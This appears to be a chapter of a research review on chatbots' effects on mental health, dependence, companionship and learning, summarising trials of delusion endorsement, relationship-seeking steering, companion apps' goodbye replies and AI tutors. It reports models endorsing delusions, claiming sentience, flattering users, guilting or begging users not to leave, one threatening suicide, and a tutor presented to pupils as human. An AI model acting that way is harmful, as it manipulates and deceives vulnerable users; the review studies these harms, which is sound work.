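In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Dohnány and colleagues put the number of weekly users that year at 700 million, which suggests that about 490,000 people a week could be at risk. ChatGPT may have made few of them ill. Roughly 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia, so a service of that size could have about two million users with the condition even if it harmed nobody. The count is also sensitive to small errors. If the detection software wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, it would add 350,000 false cases.

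The objection is therefore strong against the claim that chatbots are making large numbers of healthy people psychotic, but weaker against the claim that they make some episodes worse. A delusion's severity depends partly on how firmly the person believes it and how much they think about it, and hours of agreement could plausibly increase both. A doctor who told a manic patient "your theory will transform physics" would be at fault even if the mania came first. Illness also can't explain the results of Cheng and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to receive agreeable or critical replies, although the agreeable replies only made people surer that they were right in a quarrel.

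Mehta and colleagues point out that deliberately provoking delusions would be unethical. A company could instead give a random group of users a less agreeable version of its chatbot and compare how often signs of mania appeared or persisted with each version. To have a good chance of detecting a drop of one-fifth from a rate of 0.07%, the company would need about 570,000 people in each group, which is less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025.

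### How far newer models have improved

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts from the chatbot conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions. The researchers gave the model the real conversation up to each user message, and GPT-5.1 judged the model's reply. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour in excerpts chosen because the original chatbot had shown it.

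| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Presented itself as sentient | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 45% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 14% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 27% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 50% | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 66% | 37% |

OpenAI's models have improved greatly, but not steadily. GPT-4 Turbo, which came before GPT-4o, endorsed delusions in only 19% of replies. Grok 4.20, though newer, did worse than GPT-4o. In their crisis simulations, Liao and colleagues found a similarly wide gap between companies. A user who switches assistants may therefore get a very different response to the same belief.

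The original replies had endorsed delusions 85% of the time, but that figure is inflated because the researchers picked excerpts where this happened. The rerun of GPT-4o is a fairer baseline, though its rate may be too low because the test left out the real product's memory and hidden instructions. But the test was also unusually hard in one way, because each model had to take over a conversation that had already gone wrong. A chatbot that had questioned the belief on the first day might never have received the later messages.

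Even the best results got worse in longer conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30% of its replies, and in 41% when the researchers included 350 earlier messages before the excerpt. A company that tests only short conversations will overestimate how safe its chatbot is for the people who talk to it most.

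## Reliance and dependence

Someone may talk to a chatbot every day because it helps, because they have grown fond of it, or because they can't stop. Reliance is regular use for advice or comfort. Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person feels close to the chatbot and would miss it. Dependence is reliance that has stopped helping, causes distress when interrupted, or crowds out other people and activities.

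### What counts as dependence

Some measures of dependence come from addiction research. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists three signs: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, the person needs more of it to get the same effect, and they feel bad when it stops. Other measures concern the bond itself. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) interviewed 52 people with emotional ties to a chatbot, then built a questionnaire that treats such ties as neither good nor bad. One of its four parts measures anxiety about separation, and 33 of the interviewees had described distress when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory of them.

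Suppose a woman talks to a companion app for half an hour every evening. She rehearses awkward conversations with it, and since she started she has been seeing more of her friends. She was upset when the app went down for a day. Under the definition above, her distress alone makes her dependent, which seems wrong, since people are also upset when a good friend moves away. Distress is better treated as a warning sign that indicates dependence only when one of the other two criteria is also met. Neither is met here, because the app still helps her and she spends more time with friends.

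A man uses the same app for the same half hour, but he enjoys it less each week and has twice deleted it and reinstalled it the same night. He is dependent, although he may feel less close to the app than she does. A researcher who measured only attachment could worry about her and miss his dependence.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), by contrast, counts sharing one's private life with an AI companion among the behaviours related to emotional overreliance, and reports that it often occurred alongside sadness and distress. On that view, the woman already shows a sign of emotional overreliance because she confides in the app. But people tend to confide when they feel bad, so the sadness may have come first.

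Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, showed that liking and wanting can occur separately, which may help explain the man's behaviour. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of their brains still seemed to enjoy the taste of sugar but made no effort to get it. In addiction the reverse can happen, as when a smoker craves cigarettes more while enjoying them less.

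Wanting something without enjoying it can also be sensible. People keep up physiotherapy exercises they dislike because the exercises work. A gap between wanting and liking therefore suggests dependence only if the activity has stopped doing the person any good, so a study has to measure wanting, liking and benefit.

### Adjusting how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues did this in two randomised trials with 3,534 UK adults in total. They first needed a way to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship while changing as little else as possible.

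A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer before it produces the next token. The team took an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, and about 16,000 examples that each paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then trained a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, that made the first kind of reply more likely when they added it at one layer and less likely when they subtracted it. If *h* is the model's list of numbers at that layer and *v* is the steering vector, the steered model uses:

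*h* + λ*v*

The value of λ sets the direction and strength of the steering. At 0 the model behaves as usual. At +1 it jokes, describes its own feelings and experiences, and expresses a personal interest in the user. At −1 it is formal and distant. An instruction in the prompt could produce similar behavior, but users can persuade the model to abandon it. When simulated users asked for a different style, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

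The vector also raised the model's score on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Some of the effects may therefore come from flattery rather than friendliness.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 people for a month of weekday conversations. Each person was randomly assigned one of five values of λ, a topic (personal matters or government policy), and a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Participants rated the model after every conversation and answered questions about attachment every Friday. They also completed questionnaires on mental health, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. In the second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered similar questions roughly a month later.

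### What four weeks did

The first column of figures compares people whose model had a positive λ with people whose model had a negative λ. All ratings run from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking minus avoiding | Personal minus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort in disclosing | +2.5 | +6.7 |
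| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the avoidant ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. People had come to find the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging and the avoidant ones more engaging.

Signs of wanting did not fade in the same way. The relationship-seeking versions left people 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and this gap widened a little over the month. But most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot altogether. Many people would be sad to lose something they had got used to, so this is weaker evidence of a growing craving than a steady increase would have been.

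Reliance depended more on the topic than on the model's manner. The measure of reliance was whether people wished they could discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they had used its information or advice. The gap in reliance between personal and political conversations grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Some gap is unsurprising because advice about a job or a marriage is easier to act on than a debate about policy, but that does not explain why the gap grew.

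Appeal and attachment both peaked at a warmth level (λ) of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because people found a chatbot that claimed a life of its own off-putting. When the team scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.28. A company that made such a model somewhat friendlier could therefore expect its users to become more attached.

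Kirk and colleagues also looked for the man's pattern in individual participants. For 23% of them, liking fell over the month while sadness at parting rose. The researchers express the effect of the chatbot's manner as a number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For every 23 people, one more showed the pattern with relationship-seeking models than with avoidant ones. Between relationship-seeking models discussing personal matters and avoidant models discussing politics, the difference was one in every 11 people, or about nine percentage points.

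These figures are not rates of addiction. The method used only the direction of each person's trend, so someone whose liking fell by one point counted the same as someone who had come to dread the conversations. The friendly versions also started with higher ratings, so their ratings had more room to fall.

After a month, friendlier models had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health. The difference between relationship-seeking and avoidant versions was 0.00 standard deviations (SD) for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). People felt slightly better straight after talking to the friendlier versions, but this effect shrank too. Those who discussed personal matters ended the month 0.06 SD worse in emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference too small for most people to notice.

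A company can make people more attached to a chatbot without making them any better off. The trial provides weaker evidence on whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one, because it did not randomly assign people to have one conversation or a month of them.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the 981-person ChatGPT trial. Participants used the chatbot for at least five minutes a day in one of nine groups, each pairing a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). One questionnaire measured emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, and another measured compulsive use with harmful consequences.

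Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but both results are only correlations because participants chose how long to talk. Most participants' use was also modest. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28.

The study randomly assigned participants to voice or text. Among people who spent the same time with the chatbot, voice users scored about a tenth of a point lower than text users on a five-point dependence scale. But holding time equal can mislead when the medium affects how long people talk. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.2, so someone who typed for six minutes was unusually keen compared with someone who spoke for as long. Text users could therefore score higher on dependence in this comparison even if the medium had no effect on it.

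*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomised result. Participants were asked at the start and end of the study whether they would prefer to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the group assigned personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%, while the group assigned impersonal topics barely changed. A month of short conversations with an ordinary assistant was enough to produce this shift, without a companion app or any promise of care.

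Despite the paper's title, this is evidence of reliance rather than dependence. After allowing for time spent with the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found slightly lower dependence among people assigned personal topics than among those who could discuss anything. People may have discovered that ChatGPT was better at these conversations than they expected. They also reported a preference, and may not have confided in their friends any less.

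### Crowding out other people

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots displace human company. The researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Compared with the one-day group, people in the two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely and met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey.

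Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only 3% of the topics in the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked friends or colleagues their questions instead. An assistant can therefore displace human contact even if nobody is attached to it, by answering questions that would otherwise have started a conversation. The effect was small, though, and participants knew they were going without AI, which may have encouraged them to be more sociable or to report that they were.

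The experiment also gives some evidence that the average user can stop using AI without much distress, since two weeks without it had no detectable effect on participants' emotional state. But everyone in the study had agreed in advance to go without AI for $40 a week, and anyone who couldn't bear to would have turned the offer down.

Companion users may be different. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used chatbots most intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and tell them more a year later. In the second survey, heavily engaged users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

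The researchers interpret this as chatbots displacing time with other people, which then lowers well-being. But they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so an unhappy person may have withdrawn from friends first and turned to the chatbot afterwards. Engagement at the start had no direct link with well-being a year later, once the analysis controlled for earlier well-being and current use. The proposed effect is also small, since someone one standard deviation higher in chatbot use would be only about 0.02 standard deviations lower in well-being through lost time with others.

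The second survey was missing 743 people, nearly two-thirds of the original participants. About 700 of them had left Prolific, the site that recruited them, so few can have skipped the survey because they disliked the topic. But the heaviest users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but no adjustment can show what happened to people after they left.

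The survey is therefore a poor guide to how many users get stuck using chatbots. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped. Among the original 1,182, the share who had stopped could be anywhere from 9% to 72%, depending on how many of those who didn't return were still users. The study gives better evidence about which habits went together among those who returned.

### What companions do when a user says goodbye

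Leaving is harder if the product discourages it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and said goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and counted the replies that used emotional pressure to prolong the conversation.

The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31%. Replika and Flourish behaved very differently in the same situation, although both were advertised as offering care, Replika as "The AI companion who cares" and Flourish as a "24/7 Wellness Buddy".

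The researchers then tested the replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative ones. They were free to leave immediately. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to give up an app that used it.

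| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Would give up the app |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Begs the user not to go | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Protests that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Mentions one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 43 |

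Curiosity kept people talking after the last of these replies, while several of the others made people angry. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In the conversations the researchers read, three-quarters of the people who sent another message said again that they were leaving, many of them politely. The "one more thing" reply worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so the tactic does not need an established bond.

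The most effective tactic was also the one that people objected to least, so a company that watched only for complaints would have no reason to drop it. But it kept people less than a minute and a half longer, and the experiment did not record whether anyone came back the next day. The result shows that a reply can delay leaving, which is far short of dependence. The audit also cannot establish whether companies planned these replies. A model trained on romantic fiction might produce them unprompted, though a company that tests its product could find and remove them.

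Ending a relationship of several months with an AI may be harder than ending a chat. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had dated an AI, 13 of whom shared extracts from their conversations. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. Another tried to leave a Character.AI boyfriend who had become possessive, and the chatbot threatened suicide. A user had based that character on a mentally ill man in a novel, so the threat may have come from the role. It still frightened her, and she became wary of another AI relationship.

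Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns", features that benefit the product by using people's impulse to look after a relationship. In their clearest example, one participant's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back, then had to pay for more.

Sixteen volunteers can't show how common any of this is, especially since some had already written publicly about their relationships and all chose which extracts to share. Six of the 16 relationships had ended. Several participants had formed theirs with general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

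### Loneliness, usefulness and time

If lonely people seek out companion chatbots, most of the correlations in the Character.AI survey and the OpenAI and MIT trial are weak evidence that chatbots make people lonely. Users also bring some of their bond with a companion to other chatbots. Hwang and colleagues gave 110 companion users a plain chatbot to talk to once a week, and by the third week the users' view of it was moving towards their view of their own companion.

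Loneliness cannot explain the results of Kirk and colleagues or Zhao and colleagues, because participants were randomly assigned to use a friendlier model in the first study and to give up AI in the second. But neither team set out to recruit isolated people, for whom the alternative to a chatbot may be no company at all. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which daily texting with an AI companion reduced loneliness less than texting with a randomly assigned human peer. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them. Even if the result holds, it supports finding human company for lonely people, but is only weak evidence for taking a chatbot away from someone who has no other company.

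Depending on something helpful can also be reasonable. Diabetics depend on insulin, and most people depend on their families. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), most participants thought their AI relationships had been good for them. One used her companion to get through bad moments between twice-weekly therapy sessions, and another said hers had helped her take her medication regularly. If these accounts are right, getting such people to stop would harm them.

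This defence works only while the help lasts and the supply is secure. A pharmacist does not reformulate insulin overnight, but a companion's maker can change its personality, raise the price or close the service. When Replika removed erotic role-play, some users responded with something like grief. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) suggests that the effects of such changes may depend on the circumstances and on how the company makes them. The woman with the evening habit could reasonably accept that risk, since she has friends to turn to. The same change could be disastrous for someone who has stopped seeing other people.

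A month is a short time to study reliance or dependence. Averages can also hide a small group of people in serious trouble. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed over three million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. A trial of about a thousand people could include too few such users to affect its averages.

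In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the friendlier chatbots more engaging than the distant ones, but that advantage shrank by about a third of a point with each conversation. If it kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear by about the seventh week. Some users would probably then stop using the chatbots, as people do with most apps. Others might stay because parting had become harder, but the trial was too short to count them.

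## Tutoring systems

Schools adopt tutoring software to help pupils learn. The software needs to estimate what each pupil understands, so some programs keep a more explicit record of a person's mind than any companion app does. The record is narrow, covering such things as whether a pupil can subtract fractions. Pupils can come to rely on a tutoring program as other people rely on a chatbot, but an exam taken without the software can show whether this reliance has harmed their learning.

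### How a cognitive tutor follows a learner

Model tracing, one of two techniques used in cognitive tutors, follows a pupil through a single problem. The designers write rules for the correct steps and for common mistakes, and the program compares each line the pupil enters with the lines those rules would produce.

If the problem is 3*x* + 5 = 20 and the pupil writes 3*x* = 15, the line matches the rule for subtracting 5 from both sides, and the pupil can carry on. If the pupil writes 3*x* = 25, the line matches a rule for mistakenly adding 5 to the right-hand side, and the program displays a hint that the designers wrote for that error. If a line matches no rule, the program can only mark it wrong.

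Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994, follows a pupil across many problems. It assumes that a pupil either knows a skill or doesn't, and keeps a running probability, *p*, that they know it. It also needs the chance that a pupil who knows the skill slips and gets the answer wrong (*s*), the chance that a pupil who doesn't know it guesses right (*g*), and the chance of learning it at each step (*t*). *Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) gives the update after a correct answer:

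*p*′ = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*g*]

next estimate = *p*′ + (1 − *p*′)*t*

A pupil might start with a 0.40 probability of knowing how to subtract fractions, a 0.10 chance of a slip, a 0.20 chance of a lucky guess and a 0.10 chance of learning at each step. The probability that the pupil knows the skill and answers correctly is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the probability that they don't know it but guess correctly is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. After one correct answer, the estimated probability that the pupil knows the skill is therefore 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. Allowing for the chance that they learned from the problem raises this to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.775. With the same allowance for learning, a wrong answer would have lowered the estimate from 0.40 to about 0.17.

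A second correct answer raises the estimate to 0.945 and a third to 0.989. Designers often count a skill as mastered at 0.95, so this pupil would need three correct answers in a row. The program then uses the estimate to choose the next set of problems or the next skill, as *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) explains. The formulation in *StanBKT* (2026) also includes a chance of forgetting, which simpler versions leave out.

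A tutoring program's estimate of whether a pupil knows a skill depends heavily on the assumed chance of a lucky guess. If a pupil who can't subtract fractions copies answers from a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, a correct answer is equally likely whether or not the pupil knows the skill. A correct answer should therefore leave an estimate of 0.40 unchanged, but a program that still assumes a 20% chance of guessing correctly will raise it to 0.775. Teachers who mark homework have the same problem. *What's Old Is New* (Duchi, Hartog and Sun, 2026) warns that language models let university students get higher homework scores without learning more.

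### What a language model does differently

A tutor built on a language model usually has no rules for each step and no running estimate of the probability that the pupil knows a skill. It generates replies as any other chatbot does, so it can respond to a mistake that nobody anticipated, or to a question in the pupil's own words. But a teacher who wants to check what the pupil knows may have no estimate to look up. Some products combine the two approaches. Khan Academy uses pupils' test scores to choose their exercises and leaves the conversation to its language-model tutor, Khanmigo.

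*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on LLM tutors. Many studies judged the quality of the teaching, but far fewer tested whether the tutor adapted its help to the learner or whether people learned more. Evidence was scarcest on whether learners remembered the material later or could apply it to new problems.

A language model can also talk about things other than schoolwork. If a pupil types that they can't concentrate because their parents are separating, a cognitive tutor will treat the sentence as an incorrect algebra answer, while a language-model tutor may offer sympathy and ask a question. Unless the operator prevents this, pupils can start confiding in a homework tutor that no one chose for that purpose.

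### Do tutors help people learn?

The largest trial of a cognitive tutor tested Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, a commercial course that combines tutoring software with classroom teaching. Education Week (2013) reports that the trial involved more than 17,000 students in 147 US schools over two years. The first year showed no significant effect. In the second year, the course raised students' scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 58th.

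The software's estimates of mastery may not have caused this gain. Sales and Pane (2018) found in the trial's logs that students often moved on from a topic without showing mastery and worked through units out of order. Both were considerably more common in the second year, when the course worked better. Teachers may have learned when to overrule the program.

Language-model tutors have done well in some short trials. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,383 people AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring on questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for postgraduate study. AI and expert human tutors produced equivalent gains. One AI tutor did this for about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for the human tutors. The study comes from a company, Handshake AI, and its results may not apply to a 12-year-old in a compulsory maths session.

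Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested a tutor in that setting. Over two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, they randomly chose which grades would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in daily sessions for pupils behind in maths. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with different software. Khanmigo gave hints and asked questions but withheld answers. Pupils in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy without the AI, based on earlier research.

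Nearly all the pupils tried the tutor, but they used it little. The typical pupil sent it a message on a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial is therefore good evidence about what happens when a school provides an AI tutor, but it only weakly indicates how well the tutor teaches a pupil who talks to it.

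In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested more structured AI support with over 6,000 pupils in the same district. The AI helped pupils correct their mistakes in fewer attempts, though they spent longer on each question. A week later, the most encouraging sign of extra learning was a marginally significant gain among pupils who had the AI and also had to master a topic before moving on.

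### Better practice, worse exams

Pupils can do much better on practice problems while learning less. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) showed this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and the pupils practised problems, then took an exam on similar problems without notes or laptops.

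During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat interface much like ChatGPT. A third set had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but its prompt included the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. The marks in the table, out of 100, combine the average for classes without AI and the effects estimated in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

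| | No AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with any AI available | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without AI | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and lowered exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor, which withheld answers, raised practice marks by 127% but had no detectable effect on exam marks (the 95% confidence interval ran from about 3 marks worse to 2 marks better). Withholding answers seems to have prevented the harm, but the gains in practice did not lead to more learning.

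The two tutors differed in accuracy as well as in what they withheld. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, whereas GPT Tutor had the solutions. The trial can't fully separate the effects of these two differences, but Bastani and colleagues think that pupils mainly suffered from using GPT Base as a crutch. GPT Base's most common errors were logical ones, and these had no clear effect on pupils' marks for the matching exam problems.

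Pupils who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. Those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better than they would have without it, although they hadn't. A company that asked pupils whether its tutor was helping would have received good reviews for both versions.

Pupils took the exam right after practice, so the most likely explanation is that they learned less from the session, not that they lost skills they already had. Later experiments tested whether the same thing happens with adults, other subjects and newer models.

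### How people use the help

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, studied 1,222 adults in three experiments, two of them on fractions. Participants in the AI groups could get answers from GPT-5 but lost access to it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, they solved 57% of those problems, while participants who never had access solved 74%.

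Much of that gap may have come from how the researchers selected people for the analysis. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but people with AI could solve three without understanding fractions. In total, the analysis left out 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. The second experiment screened people with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who had used AI also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but this time the difference could easily have been due to chance.

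The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had done similarly well beforehand, but participants chose how to use the AI. Nobody's pay depended on getting the problems right, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about solving them.

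AI can also increase what people learn in a fixed time. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken immediately afterwards without it. The researchers estimate that about a fifth of this gain came from some of these students breaking the rules during the test. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the advantage was 0.21 SD, which could be due to chance.

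Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. The 9% who only had it do the work for them (fewer than ten people) submitted essays rated 1.5 standard deviations better than those written without AI. When they wrote another essay unaided a week later, the advantage was gone. Contractor and Reyes also compared six experiments that steered people towards using the same AI tool as a tutor. Steering improved later test scores in four of them, including the Turkish one, but written advice to university students reduced copying without improving exam results.

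Together, these trials make it unlikely that AI help harms learning in general. Contractor and Reyes collected 14 other studies, in which the average gain was 0.19 SD. The harm appears mainly when the AI does the thinking that the learner was meant to do. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary pupils in which the AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam marks, while those who spent as long on it as pupils without AI did just as well as them.

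The pupils who used GPT Base partly fit the definition of dependence, because they relied on help that didn't teach them. But the trial did not examine whether they would have kept using it by choice, or how they felt without it. Khanmigo had the opposite problem, since most pupils barely used it.

A tutor that withholds answers is safer, but pupils can get them from ChatGPT in another tab. Staff in the Turkish classrooms prevented this, but at home there may be no one to check. Still, careful design doesn't have to put pupils off. In a trial with 2,440 secondary students, *The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte, 2025) found that a chatbot tailored to the curriculum raised the share who completed a module by 9.7 percentage points, while a generic one lowered it by 5 points.

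### Opinions as well as skills

A pupil who uses AI to help write an essay on the death penalty may adopt the opinion in the suggested text. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that side as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they agreed with it.

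A second experiment by some of the same researchers, published in March 2026, covered more topics, including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, biased suggestions changed people's attitudes even when they used none of the suggested text. Warnings before or after the task did not reduce the effect.

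*Reactive Writers* (2026), based on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions, reports that writers often started judging the AI's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then developed the ideas it had suggested. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text. For a pupil, working out what to think may be the purpose of the essay, so the same habit could affect both their opinion and what they learn.

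The researchers in both writing experiments deliberately biased the assistant. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested whether a model could shift opinions without being told to slant its writing. They had 1,912 people read Wikipedia or GPT-4o summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968. The summaries were factually accurate, but people who read those GPT-4o wrote without such instructions gave slightly more liberal opinions on related issues, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale against 3.47 for Wikipedia's readers.

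That difference is 0.14 SD, half the effect of summaries that the researchers deliberately gave a liberal slant. It is about four times the average effect of the assistant that covertly argued about basic income for eight weeks, but Shu and colleagues asked for people's opinions right after they read the text. Two events are also too few to establish how a model presents history in general, and Wikipedia is only one standard of neutrality.

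None of these experiments tested schoolchildren or a complete tutoring product. A history tutor might have a chance to influence political opinions in every lesson, though a maths tutor would have few. Children may have fewer settled opinions, but they hear about the same events from teachers, parents and classmates. With parents' consent, researchers could give different classes tutors that emphasised different parts of the same history, then compare the pupils' knowledge and opinions a term later.

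### Where the comparison with therapy fails

Learning is easier to test than recovery from depression. Researchers usually measure depression by asking people how they feel, whereas an exam can show that pupils have misjudged their own progress, as one did in Turkey. But an exam only measures what its questions cover. A good algebra mark can't show whether a pupil will remember the method next year, let alone whether a tutor has changed the pupil's opinions or become their main confidant.

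Schools often choose the tutor their pupils use, whereas people usually choose a therapy app for themselves. This makes the first premise about therapeutic framing more plausible, because only a head teacher or school district has to believe the promise of help, and they can then give the product to thousands of pupils. The arrangement also offers some protection, because a school can prevent a tutor from giving answers, monitor its use and replace it if marks fall, which is more than most people can do with a companion app.

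Most users of school tutors are also minors, who have less say in what they use and may know less about it. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial by Google DeepMind and the education company Eedi in five UK secondary schools, where the platform presented the tutor to pupils as human. In some sessions an AI drafted the messages, and a human tutor checked each one before sending it. Pupils in those sessions did at least as well as pupils taught by humans alone. The checking was a safeguard, but a pupil who confided in the tutor would not have known that an AI had drafted the replies.

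### What review a school tutor passes

US federal reviewers examine studies of teaching products, often long after schools have started using the products. In 2009 the What Works Clearinghouse, a service of the Department of Education, considered 14 studies of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I and found that only one met its standards. That study compared ten classrooms using the course with nine others during the 2000–01 school year.

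The department's Institute of Education Sciences funded the much larger trial with almost $6 million, starting in 2007. The results came out in 2013, and the What Works Clearinghouse (2016) gave the study its highest rating for quality. Schools can use such a review to check whether the evidence for a course is sound, but the review does not license the course, and schools can buy products that the Clearinghouse has never reviewed.

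Language-model tutors change faster than multi-year reviews can assess them. In January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically on the exercise page. This had no detectable effect on how often pupils used Khanmigo, but Khan Academy introduced a bigger redesign after the trial's sessions had ended, so the results apply to an older version.

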